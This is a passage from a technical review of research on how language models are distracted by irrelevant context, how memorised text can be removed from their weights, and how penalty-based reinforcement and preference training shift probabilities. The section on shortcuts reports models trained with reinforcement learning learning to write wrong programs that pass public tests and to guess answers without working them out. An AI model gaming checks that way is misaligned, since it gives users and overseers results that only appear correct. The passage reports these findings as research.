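All 13 models scored above 60% on each of three automatic measures of similarity. GPT-4o scored 77%, 70% and 85%. If a fraction $f$ of the pairs leak and the rest split evenly, the score is $f + (1-f)/2$, so 77% corresponds to leakage in about 54% of pairs. Human judges were slightly more conservative, giving Llama 3 70B Instruct 67%, compared with 71% to 77% on the automatic measures.

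Instruction tuning increased leakage in all five pairs of Llama models, by between a fraction of a point and about nine points. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning favours specific, informative answers over generic ones, which may lead models to take details from the prompt.

How serious this is depends on what the model should have done. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger influence than would be expected in natural text, but they compare each completion with a control prompt rather than with natural text. The model's task is to continue the sentence, not to predict the most likely job of a real person who likes yellow. A person finishing the sentence might also assume that the writer mentioned yellow for a reason, and next-token training rewards a model for making the same guess.

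Marcus (2025), in *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, takes a harsher view, citing the result as a case of "statistics without comprehension" in which models learn correlations between words rather than concepts. Leakage across languages counts against the claim about words and concepts. When the detail was in Chinese or Hebrew and the rest of the prompt was in English, human judges still found leak rates above 70% for GPT-4o, so the association can't depend only on which English words occur together.

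### When longer reasoning adds to the distraction

Gema and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes makes models less accurate on questions with irrelevant details, even though it gives them a chance to label those details as irrelevant. One of their questions mentions an apple and an orange, adds a riddle about a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange, and asks how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, nearly every answer was 2. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy dropped from almost 100% to between 85% and 90%. The models' written reasoning often included the simple answer, then returned to the probabilities.

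The effect varied by model and by distractor. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on these questions. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, o3's accuracy rose with more reasoning, while Claude Opus 4's fell to about 80%.

The evidence that longer reasoning itself causes errors is fairly good for Claude Opus 4 and weak for DeepSeek R1. In one experiment, the researchers took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest, but confusion may have caused both the longer reasoning and the wrong answers. This is less of a problem in the other experiment, where the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves. Claude Opus 4 still got worse with a larger budget, and R1 did not. Even for Claude, the budgets came with instructions such as "think harder", which might imply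 that a simple question has a catch.

In a related test on real data, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study was the best predictor (a correlation of 0.73), but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. The model's initial weighting of these facts was reasonable, and reasoning without examples made it worse.

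Irrelevant text can also make reasoning shorter. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad maths problems. Qwen3.5-27B then wrote about 16,400 tokens of reasoning per problem instead of 28,800, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In a related model, Qwen3-32B, most of the missing reasoning was the checking that normally follows the first candidate answer. Fine-tuning aimed at the problem had only a limited effect.

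Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report the reverse pattern for distractors that resemble the question. As the resemblance increased, the reasoning grew longer and accuracy fell. These findings are compatible if a model can dismiss text from Shakespeare in one sentence but has to examine a plausible distractor in detail.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

High average scores, like those of recent models on GSM-IC, can hide a good deal of distraction. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. But on the worst-affected tenth of questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its accuracy fell by 10 points after a correction for random variation, and GPT-5.4's fell by 26. Improvements on other questions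 offset most of these losses, and the affected questions differed from model to model.

Reasoning helped here. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut the fall on its worst tenth from 20 points to 6, probably because the filler, unlike the riddles about fruit, contained nothing to reason about.

Ordinary post-training made these shifts larger. In Gemma 4 12B, the drop on the worst tenth of questions from the original MMLU grew from 24.5 points before post-training to 40.7 after it, even though average accuracy rose by 20 points. In Olmo 3, both supervised fine-tuning and preference training increased the instability. Together with the Llama results on leakage, this suggests that training a model to be helpful does not by itself teach it to ignore irrelevant information, and that developers who want that ability probably have to train for it.

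### Rewarding the right source

Lee and colleagues used a broad training set, in which a question could come with a useful hint, a distractor, both or neither. The distractors were random documents, unrelated chat histories and "hard negatives", which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of reinforcement learning (RL). Outcome-only RL rewarded correct final answers, and the other kind added a rationale-aware reward (RARE) for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of the reasoning.

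The test covered eleven benchmarks, including document search, mathematics, social bias and the use of software tools. These are the average scores with hard negatives:

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Outcome-only RL | RL with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

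"Untrained" means without this extra training. Fine-tuning hurt both Qwen models badly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning avoided this. The reward for using the right source added about two points in each case.

The DeepSeek row makes the gain from RARE look larger than it is, because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. The untrained model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores rises from 27 to 42 with RARE, which is still a large gain. For the largest model, the gain was under three points on either kind of average.

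Fine-tuning worked well for Yang and colleagues but badly for Lee and colleagues. Yang and colleagues trained and tested on one artificial task, where it hardly matters if the model forgets everything else. Lee and colleagues tested on tasks that the training data did not closely match, so forgetting hurt performance.

Their results are evidence that resistance to distraction can carry over to new questions and new tasks. They do not show whether it extends to new kinds of distractor, because the test used the same three kinds as training, with hard negatives produced by the same procedure.

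### Training against distractors that keep changing

A fixed set of distractors has the drawback that a model may learn to recognise that set. In *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own. A single network plays two roles, an adversary that adds a misleading hint to a maths problem and a reasoner that has to solve the problem anyway. Let $p(q)$ be the reasoner's success rate on problem $q$ alone and $p(q,h)$ its success rate with hint $h$. The adversary's reward is

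$$R(q,h) = p(q) - p(q,h).$$

If the reasoner solves a problem in 7 of 8 attempts without the hint and in 3 of 8 with it, the adversary receives a reward of 0.5. If the reasoner solves a problem only once in 8 attempts without the hint, the adversary can receive at most 0.125, so training concentrates on problems that the reasoner can solve but may get wrong when given a hint. The reasoner is rewarded for each correct answer, with or without a hint. As it improves, old hints stop working and the adversary has to find new ones.

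This improved performance on ordinary maths problems given without hints. Across seven benchmarks, the average score of Qwen3-4B rose from 47.8 to 58.0, while two standard forms of reinforcement learning with the same training budget reached 52.1 and 53.7. Hints that a model had written in advance helped less than hints that evolved, even when that model was the stronger Gemini 3 Flash.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also tested the model on distractors it had not trained against, so theirs is the most useful of these studies on new kinds of distraction. After training, the degradation in performance caused by distractors fell from 9.39 to 4.91 on altered MMLU questions, and from 19.03 to 16.21 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. But it rose slightly, from 2.96 to 3.05, on school maths problems with irrelevant sentences, the closest of the three tests to the example of Lena's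 pencils. The untrained model was already fairly robust on these problems, so there was little to gain.

The benefit of training on misleading hints in maths carried over to distractors in other subjects, though unevenly. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the adversary. The comparison includes the original model and three models trained with helpful hints, but not the models that had the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so better general reasoning might account for some of the improvement.

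### Ignoring too much

A model can become harder to distract by giving less weight to everything in its context, including details that matter. *Seirênes* runs this risk because every hint in its training was meant to mislead, so a model that ignored all hints would do well. The distractor tests above would not reveal this problem, because the text they add is never useful. Lee and colleagues' design is less prone to it, since some of their training questions came with a useful hint and RARE rewarded the model for using it.

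An experiment on the internals of five open models gives a better idea of the trade-off. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" before the prompt lowered the output score for "Berlin" by 1.1, although the sentence proposes no other answer. Adding a statement that Germany's capital is Berlin raised the score by 4.8.

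They first replaced the output of the attention heads in a model's middle layers, at the position where the model answers, with the output from a run without the extra text. This restored 41–90% of the score lost to irrelevant text, but also removed 45–87% of the benefit of helpful text.

Blocking only about ten heads per model from attending to the added text worked better. Kukreja and colleagues chose heads in which attention to the irrelevant text went along with weaker support for the right answer, mainly because the heads took less from the question. They left out heads that retrieve useful information. Blocking the chosen heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. They had chosen the heads using simple factual recall, so the same few heads contribute to distraction in quite different tasks.

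This suggests that a model can ignore irrelevant text without losing much of its ability to use relevant text. But like attention routing for overwritten values, the method requires specifying what to suppress, and in Lena's problem the distractor is between two relevant sentences.

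## Removing word co-occurrence and memorised text from the weights

Distraction can also come from a model's own weights. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, argued this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy sees pretraining as doing two unrelated things, filling a network with knowledge and building the internal algorithms that let it solve problems and pick up patterns from its context. "You don't need or want the knowledge," Karpathy said, arguing that models rely on it too much and do badly when a task differs from what is common on the internet.

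Karpathy would therefore like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", a model that can reason but looks facts up. He thinks people benefit from being poor at memorising because it forces them to find general patterns. He guessed that a billion parameters might be enough for such a core, compared with about a trillion in the best models of the time. He would keep some basic knowledge, since a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason on its own.

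Karpathy had run into the problem while writing nanochat, a small clone of ChatGPT. He had written his own code to spread training over several processors, replacing a standard piece of software, and the coding models kept trying to put the standard version back. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, reports seeing the same behaviour but doubts that knowledge usually gets in the way. He argues that a person with the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge would be rather dumb in practice. He predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong because thinking draws on knowledge and varied context, though he allows that remembering everything could make it harder to pick out what is worth remembering.

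The dispute is about whether developers can remove memorised material from the weights without damaging a model's reasoning and, separately, whether removing it improves that reasoning.

### Word pairs and usable facts

Some of the best evidence that memorisation can be a hindrance comes from models learning new facts. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 pairs of linked facts, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for lions. One set of training texts stated each fact plainly in ten wordings. Another set only implied it. With real names, a text in the second set would assign red to London, green to Paris and blue to Rome, then add that the capital of France is green.

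In the plain texts, "Paris" appears with "France" more often than any other city does, so a model can predict "Paris" just by learning which words go together. In the indirect texts, London and Rome appear with France equally often. To predict "green" reliably, a model has to connect France with Paris and then find the colour of Paris.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of the two sets, using ordinary next-token training. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B in per cent.

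| Type of question | Plain statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ("Which animal is Copperton famous for?") | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparing the animals of two cities | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-step ("Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?") | 38.8 | 92.5 |

Simple questions don't reveal the difference. A larger model didn't help either. Llama 3 70B got 35.0% of the two-step questions right after plain statements and 91.2% after indirect ones.

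A test with negation suggests that the plain statements had mostly taught the models that certain words belong together. After training on those statements, the 8B model gave "Copperton" almost exactly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Trained on the indirect texts instead, the same pretrained model made "Copperton" about 30 times as likely after "is" as after "is not" (assuming natural logarithms), so it could handle the negation.

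To locate the new knowledge, Zhang and colleagues reset the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values layer by layer. In models that had learned from plain statements, the answers to simple questions depended on the middle layers. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever texts the model had learned from. So the word pairs and the usable facts are largely in different layers, and a developer can delete one while keeping most of the other.

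A method called active forgetting uses this to improve learning from plain statements. Once a model has learned the word pairs, its loss can't go any lower, so further training doesn't teach it the relation between them. Active forgetting trains the model normally, then resets the upper two-thirds of the layers to their pretrained values. This raises the loss sharply, and a second round of training on the same texts can then improve the lower layers, which keep what they learned in the first.

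| Multi-step questions, accuracy in % | 8B, ordinary | 8B, with reset | 70B, ordinary | 70B, with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 38.8 | 51.2 | 35.0 | 46.2 |
| Facts recently added to Wikipedia | 61.3 | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Wikipedia articles | 30.9 | 33.0 | 37.3 | 38.6 |

Training only the lower layers from the start did not have this effect, probably because the model learned the word pairs in those layers instead. The reset also helps on real text, but the benefit shrinks to one or two percentage points on whole articles. Rewriting the facts as indirect references worked better than forgetting and brought the 8B model to 74.6% on the recent Wikipedia facts.

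These results support Karpathy's view that easy memorisation can block something more useful. But here the more useful thing is also knowledge, the same fact in a form the model can reason with, and the model ends up knowing more than it would have without the reset. The forgetting is also temporary, because the second round trains every layer and the model can learn the word pairs again.

### Loss curvature

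Karpathy's proposal would need a method that works on a whole pretrained model. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing one. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, removed memorised passages without specifying which ones to remove.

Their method relies on how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. Suppose that a trained model has weights $\theta$, and that someone moves them a small distance $\epsilon$ in some direction $v$. Near a minimum of the loss,

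$$L(\theta + \epsilon v) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\, v^\top H v,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The number $v^\top H v$ is the curvature in that direction. If it is high, a small change makes predictions much worse, and if it is near zero, the change hardly matters.

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature, since even a slight change to the relevant weights stops a model from reciting a passage. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose 1,000 texts all rely on one direction in the weights, with a curvature of 1 for each text and therefore an average of 1. A direction that matters only to one memorised passage might have a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest, averaging 0.1. Memorised passages therefore tend to depend on directions that look flat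 on average, while widely shared abilities depend on curved ones.

The Hessian has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so nobody can compute it for a large model. The team used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two smaller matrices for each weight matrix $W$. One is $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, where $a$ is the input to $W$, and the other is $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of $W$. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The weight matrix is then a sum of simple components,

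$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

Each component reads the input along $v_j$ and writes to the output along $u_i$. Its approximate curvature is $\lambda_i \mu_j$, which is large if inputs are typically large along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to changes along $u_i$.

The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and sets $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. The researchers applied it to 3 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2, changing only the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token position separately. They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of ordinary text, but used known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

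### What the edit removed

When given the first 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised, the original model recited the next 48 without a mistake 99.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% after the edit. Its recitation of historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to design the edit, fell to 16.1%. Balanced Subnet, a competing method that uses a forget set to learn which weights to switch off, did nearly as well on the passages (6.0%), but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit thus generalised much better to untargeted memorised text.

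Its effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model made arithmetic errors even when its reasoning was otherwise intact. In a word problem about sheep, it wrote the same working as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The damage to factual recall depended on how common a fact was. Accuracy hardly changed for relations such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies.

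It is unclear why arithmetic resembles recitation here. The model may have memorised many sums, or exact calculation may need specialised mechanisms that the model uses on few texts. Merullo and colleagues say their results can't settle this, because a direction can have low average curvature for either reason. The edit is better described as removing rarely used weights than as removing knowledge.

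Those weights did help to predict text, as one would expect if next-token training keeps anything that improves prediction. The edit raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on ordinary documents from 19.0 to 22.8, so the model gave the correct token about 17% less probability on geometric average. Curvature may also matter less than the theory suggests. A simpler edit, which removes the weakest components of the weight matrices without using any data, cut recitation to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. On a 1-billion-parameter model, though, the curvature edit was clearly better on the quotations.

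The removed text can probably return. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased it completely, and they expect further training to bring some of it back. Even changing the position of the prompts doubled the average length of exact recitation, from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. That is still far short of 48, but the edit changed only three layers, and the others may hold much of the information needed to rebuild a passage. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests of unlearning, a little fine-tuning reversed most of the apparent forgetting. Until someone tries fine-tuning the edited OLMo2, it is safer to call its memories suppressed than erased.

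### Switching off attention heads

Attention also contributes to recitation. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave every attention head a switch and trained only the switches, leaving the weights unchanged. The training penalised each head that stayed on and any rise in the model's loss on a sample of text. With Wikipedia articles as the sample, the training switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019.

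The number of training passages that GPT-2-XL could continue word for word for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, a drop of 91.5%. Its perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. In two Pythia models, the number of passages recited fell from 20,000 to 2,875 in one and 3,500 in the other, and perplexity again improved slightly.

As a control, the researchers switched off the same number of heads at random. This cut GPT-2-XL's recitations to 330, fewer than with the chosen heads, but raised its perplexity to 147. In the Pythia models, random pruning removed somewhat less recitation than targeted pruning and more than doubled perplexity. So almost any pruning on this scale stops a model from reciting, and the main benefit of choosing the heads carefully is that the model can still predict ordinary text. (The random counts for GPT-2-XL are identical in another experiment that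 removed fewer heads, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

Recitation is fragile partly because the researchers count a passage as recited only if every token is correct. If a model got each token right 93% of the time, independently, it would complete only about 10% of 32-token passages, so a fairly small loss of accuracy could produce most of the drop. Changes in the model's confidence are better evidence that the pruning is selective. On memorised text, the average gap between the scores of GPT-2-XL's two most likely tokens fell from 7.7 to 3.9, which reduces the odds between them from roughly 2,200 to 1 to about 50 to 1. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.0 to 1.8.

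However, this is little evidence about a cognitive core, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured how well the pruned models predicted text, but not whether they could still recall facts or reason. Perplexity may also have improved only because the model had adapted to Wikipedia, since the researchers chose the heads using the same kind of text. Anyone who has the model can also switch the heads back on.

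### Training without memorising

Another approach would be to stop a network from memorising in the first place. Gwern Branwen (2024) suggests a way to do this in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, but gives it a confidence rating of "unlikely". The idea is that ordinary training settles into the nearest good solution, which relies on memorised data and shortcuts, while a solution that generalises as people do may lie much further away.

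To reach it, Branwen would train an enormous network, perhaps with 100 trillion parameters, on only about 100 million words of varied and carefully filtered text. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, would swing repeatedly between high and low. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, a step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance $x$ from the minimum to

$$x' = (1 - \eta h)\,x.$$

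At a learning rate of 0.1, each step halves the weights' distance from a minimum with a curvature of 5, so they settle there. If the curvature is 30, each step doubles the distance and the weights move away. A high learning rate should therefore "catapult" the network out of narrow solutions, which Branwen associates with memorising, until it reaches a wide one. The network's large size is supposed to provide smooth paths between solutions.

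The supporting evidence is indirect. It includes training runs in which a changing learning rate makes the loss spike and then reach a new low, the observation that people forget most of their childhood yet generalise well, and grokking. Branwen also mentions evidence against the idea. Memorising facts through spaced repetition seems to help people understand a subject, and grokking begins with memorisation.

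Merullo and colleagues' work suggests a further difficulty. A passage that produces high curvature on its own adds very little to the average over many texts. If each training step averages over a large batch, a high learning rate might not remove the passage from the weights. Smaller batches might work better, but they would make training on this scale even slower.

Branwen suggests testing the idea first on arithmetic, by setting aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and looking for a training schedule that makes errors on them fall faster as training grows. A catapulted network should do worse than an ordinary one for most of its training, so a failed run would be hard to distinguish from one that needed more time.

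### Whether a core remains

The edited OLMo2 resembles Karpathy's cognitive core in several ways. It can reason about non-numerical problems and use text it is given, and it has kept common facts while losing rare ones. Its poor arithmetic is a problem because the core is meant to keep the ability to solve problems, though a calculator could make up for some of that. Karpathy therefore seems to be right that a model can lose much of its memorised text and still reason about as well as before.

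There is much less support for the claim that a model would reason better without its memories. If memories were a serious distraction, removing them should have improved logical reasoning, but the scores barely changed. One of the examples Merullo and colleagues give of an improvement is also unconvincing. The task was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", and the edited model correctly answered "False" where the original had answered "True". But the edited model grouped the terms in the wrong order and got an intermediate value wrong. Its answer was right only because these errors didn't affect the result.

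The same team found a clear benefit in an image classifier trained on a dataset with 10% random labels. Removing low-curvature components raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, and the classifier then gave the true label for about two-thirds of the images it had learned with a random one. There is less reason to expect a benefit from forgetting memorised quotations, because they are usually correct, whereas nearly all the memorised labels were false.

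The most direct attempt to produce such a core is also the smallest. In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to forget which countries 15 cities belong to. Its recall fell from 100% to zero, but it still answered correctly when the prompt supplied the fact. The model also began to write out its steps on unrelated maths problems, which the researchers tentatively attribute to capacity freed by forgetting. They acknowledge that other parts of the training could have caused this. That explanation seems more likely, since 15 facts can take up only a tiny fraction of the model's capacity.

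Mowshowitz's objection is strongest for tasks that combine recall and reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, treat the two as ends of a continuum because most tasks need both. For example, a model can't answer the two-step questions about Andoria without the facts, or answer them reliably if it has learned the facts only as pairs of words. A core could look such facts up, but it would first have to identify which ones it needed.

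A fairer test of Karpathy's complaint would use tasks in which memory and context conflict. Researchers could take a program that departs from the usual conventions, as nanochat did, give it to the original and edited versions of a model, and count how often each version replaces the unusual code with standard code.

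## Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement and preference training

When developers want a model to stop relying on something, they usually train it to make bad answers less likely, rather than editing its weights by hand. The penalty applies to the answer, not to the cue behind it. A model that answers "Paris" because of an outdated address could learn to disregard old addresses, or it could just learn not to answer "Paris".

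### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model has to name Mia's current city. It gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Milan" 0.3 and "Rome", the correct answer, 0.1. Let $z_j$ be the output score of token $j$ and $p_j$ its probability after the softmax. To penalise token $k$, training lowers $\log p_k$, whose derivative with respect to its own score is $1-p_k$ and with respect to any other score is $-p_j$. Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

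$$\Delta z_k = -\eta(1-p_k), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq k).$$

With $\eta = 1$, penalising "Paris" lowers its score by 0.4 and raises "Milan" by 0.3 and "Rome" by 0.1. The new probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Of the 0.16 that "Paris" lost, "Milan" received 0.14, simply because it was already more likely than "Rome". The penalty contains no information about which alternative is right. (Gradient ascent on a forget set, a basic unlearning method, makes the same update.)

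If training continues, the model will start to answer "Milan", be penalised for that too, and eventually answer "Rome". Elimination works with three cities, but a long answer has too many wrong versions to eliminate, so the model must already be fairly likely to produce the right one.

A penalty barely lowers the probability of a wrong answer the model is confident in, because $1-p_k$ is close to zero. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.99, one penalty would lower it by less than 0.001. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) identifies this as a waste of training effort. It is also a problem for forgetting, because the habits that most need removing may be the ones the model is most confident in.

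Penalising an unlikely answer causes a different problem. If the correct city were "Milan" and training penalised "Rome", the probabilities would become 0.71 for "Paris", 0.26 for "Milan" and 0.03 for "Rome". "Milan" loses probability although training did not penalise it, and "Paris", the leading wrong answer, gains. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. The most likely of the other outputs always gains probability, and it gains more the less likely the penalised output was. According to *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), squeezing is one reason reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives.

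### Training only on wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that penalising wrong answers can work very well, even without rewarding correct ones. They had models attempt 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset eight times each and checked the final answers automatically. They then trained one version of each model only on its correct attempts, to make those more likely, and another only on its wrong attempts, to make those less likely.

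The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new MATH problems and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a standard algorithm that compares each attempt with the others on the same problem.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
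|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong attempts raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did, and with 256 attempts the model could still solve every problem it could solve before. After training on correct attempts, it could no longer solve some of them. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less reliable, because the competition has only 30 problems and a difference of 6.6 points is two problems. Results on a third benchmark, AMC23, were similar.

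Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the softmax. A penalty moves probability from a wrong step to the other steps in proportion to their existing probabilities. The penalties stop once the model stops making the mistake. Rewarding a correct attempt, by contrast, lowers the score of every alternative, including other correct ones.

A second experiment supports the account that penalties bring out what the model can already do rather than teach it new methods. The researchers switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode and trained the model by penalising wrong attempts. Its pass@1 on MATH rose to 94.0, compared with 94.5 with the mode switched on. Training on correct attempts brought no improvement.

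How well the method works depends on the starting model, and training doesn't stay stable for long. Zhu and colleagues themselves saw performance fall after hundreds of steps. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models with a different set of problems. Training on wrong attempts matched full reinforcement learning at 32 attempts only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It made a DeepSeek model worse, and Qwen3-8B-Base began to produce garbled text. One would expect garbling if penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens and nothing moves it towards good ones. *AGPO* (2026) adds that learning from penalties alone improves pass@1 slowly.

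There is also less support now for some claims that the original model overtakes the trained one as the number of attempts, $k$, grows. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) re-examined nine public models and found that, at ordinary limits on answer length, none of these crossovers remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Two small models did show a real crossover when they were allowed longer answers.

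Results on programming are more favourable. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B only on its failed programs from one benchmark and tested it on three others. Its average pass@16 on those three rose from 32.8% to 38.7%. Penalties can therefore improve performance on problems outside the training set.

### Shortcuts that pass the checks

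Xu and colleagues also provide some of the most relevant evidence on shortcuts. Their training used only the public tests that come with each programming problem. On the CodeContests benchmark, there are about two of these per problem, while the full set averages 12. A program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, but before training, 20.7% of the programs that passed were wrong too.

GRPO rewards every program that passes, including wrong ones. After GRPO training, the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose. The researchers' method, NOPO, never rewards a pass. It penalises each failure in proportion to how many of the model's 16 attempts at that problem passed. It skips problems where none passed, because a penalty there would not shift probability towards anything useful. After NOPO training, the share of wrong programs among those that passed fell to 16.6%.

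Part of this fall could be because the model wrote more correct programs. The share of wrong programs that pass the public tests is a better measure, and it fell only from 8.7% to 7.6%. Training had not penalised those programs, though, so penalising visible failures seems to have slightly reduced hidden ones as well.

The improvement also carried over to three unfamiliar benchmarks. After training on CodeContests, average pass@16 on these was 29.5% with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% for the original model. However, GRPO did much better on a single attempt at the training problems, scoring 37.2% against NOPO's 26.9%. Long runs dominated by penalties could also become unstable, so the researchers used the last version saved before that happened.

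Rewards for correct answers can strengthen a shortcut even when the answer check is accurate. When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on correct attempts, it learned to guess answers without working them out. In *ContextRL* (2026), which trained models on images and text, 8.9% of the sampled responses reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have rewarded all of them. Penalties for wrong answers don't reward such responses, but they also don't discourage a shortcut that keeps producing correct answers.

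### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Preference training combines a penalty with a reward, which ought to give the freed probability somewhere to go. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form, the loss depends on the difference

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a whole answer to prompt $x$, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The loss falls whenever this difference grows, even if both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement.

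Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, even with one prompt and one-token answers. In one experiment, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely.

The softmax calculation above can't produce this result, because it lets every score move independently. In a real network, each token's score is the dot product of the final vector and that token's own vector, so the scores of tokens with similar vectors move together. Training on the pair shifts the final vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Suppose that "No" is $(2, 0)$, "Never" is $(3, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(-2, 0)$, with the first number for negation and the second for emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is $(-1, -1)$, and a step of that size changes the score of "No" by $-2$, "Never" by $-4$ and "Yes" by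 $+2$. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. Add up the vectors at every token of the preferred answer to get $H^+$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $H^-$. The score is

$$H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. Sorting training pairs by this score put them in exactly the right order of displacement on a standard preference dataset. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other predicted nothing useful.

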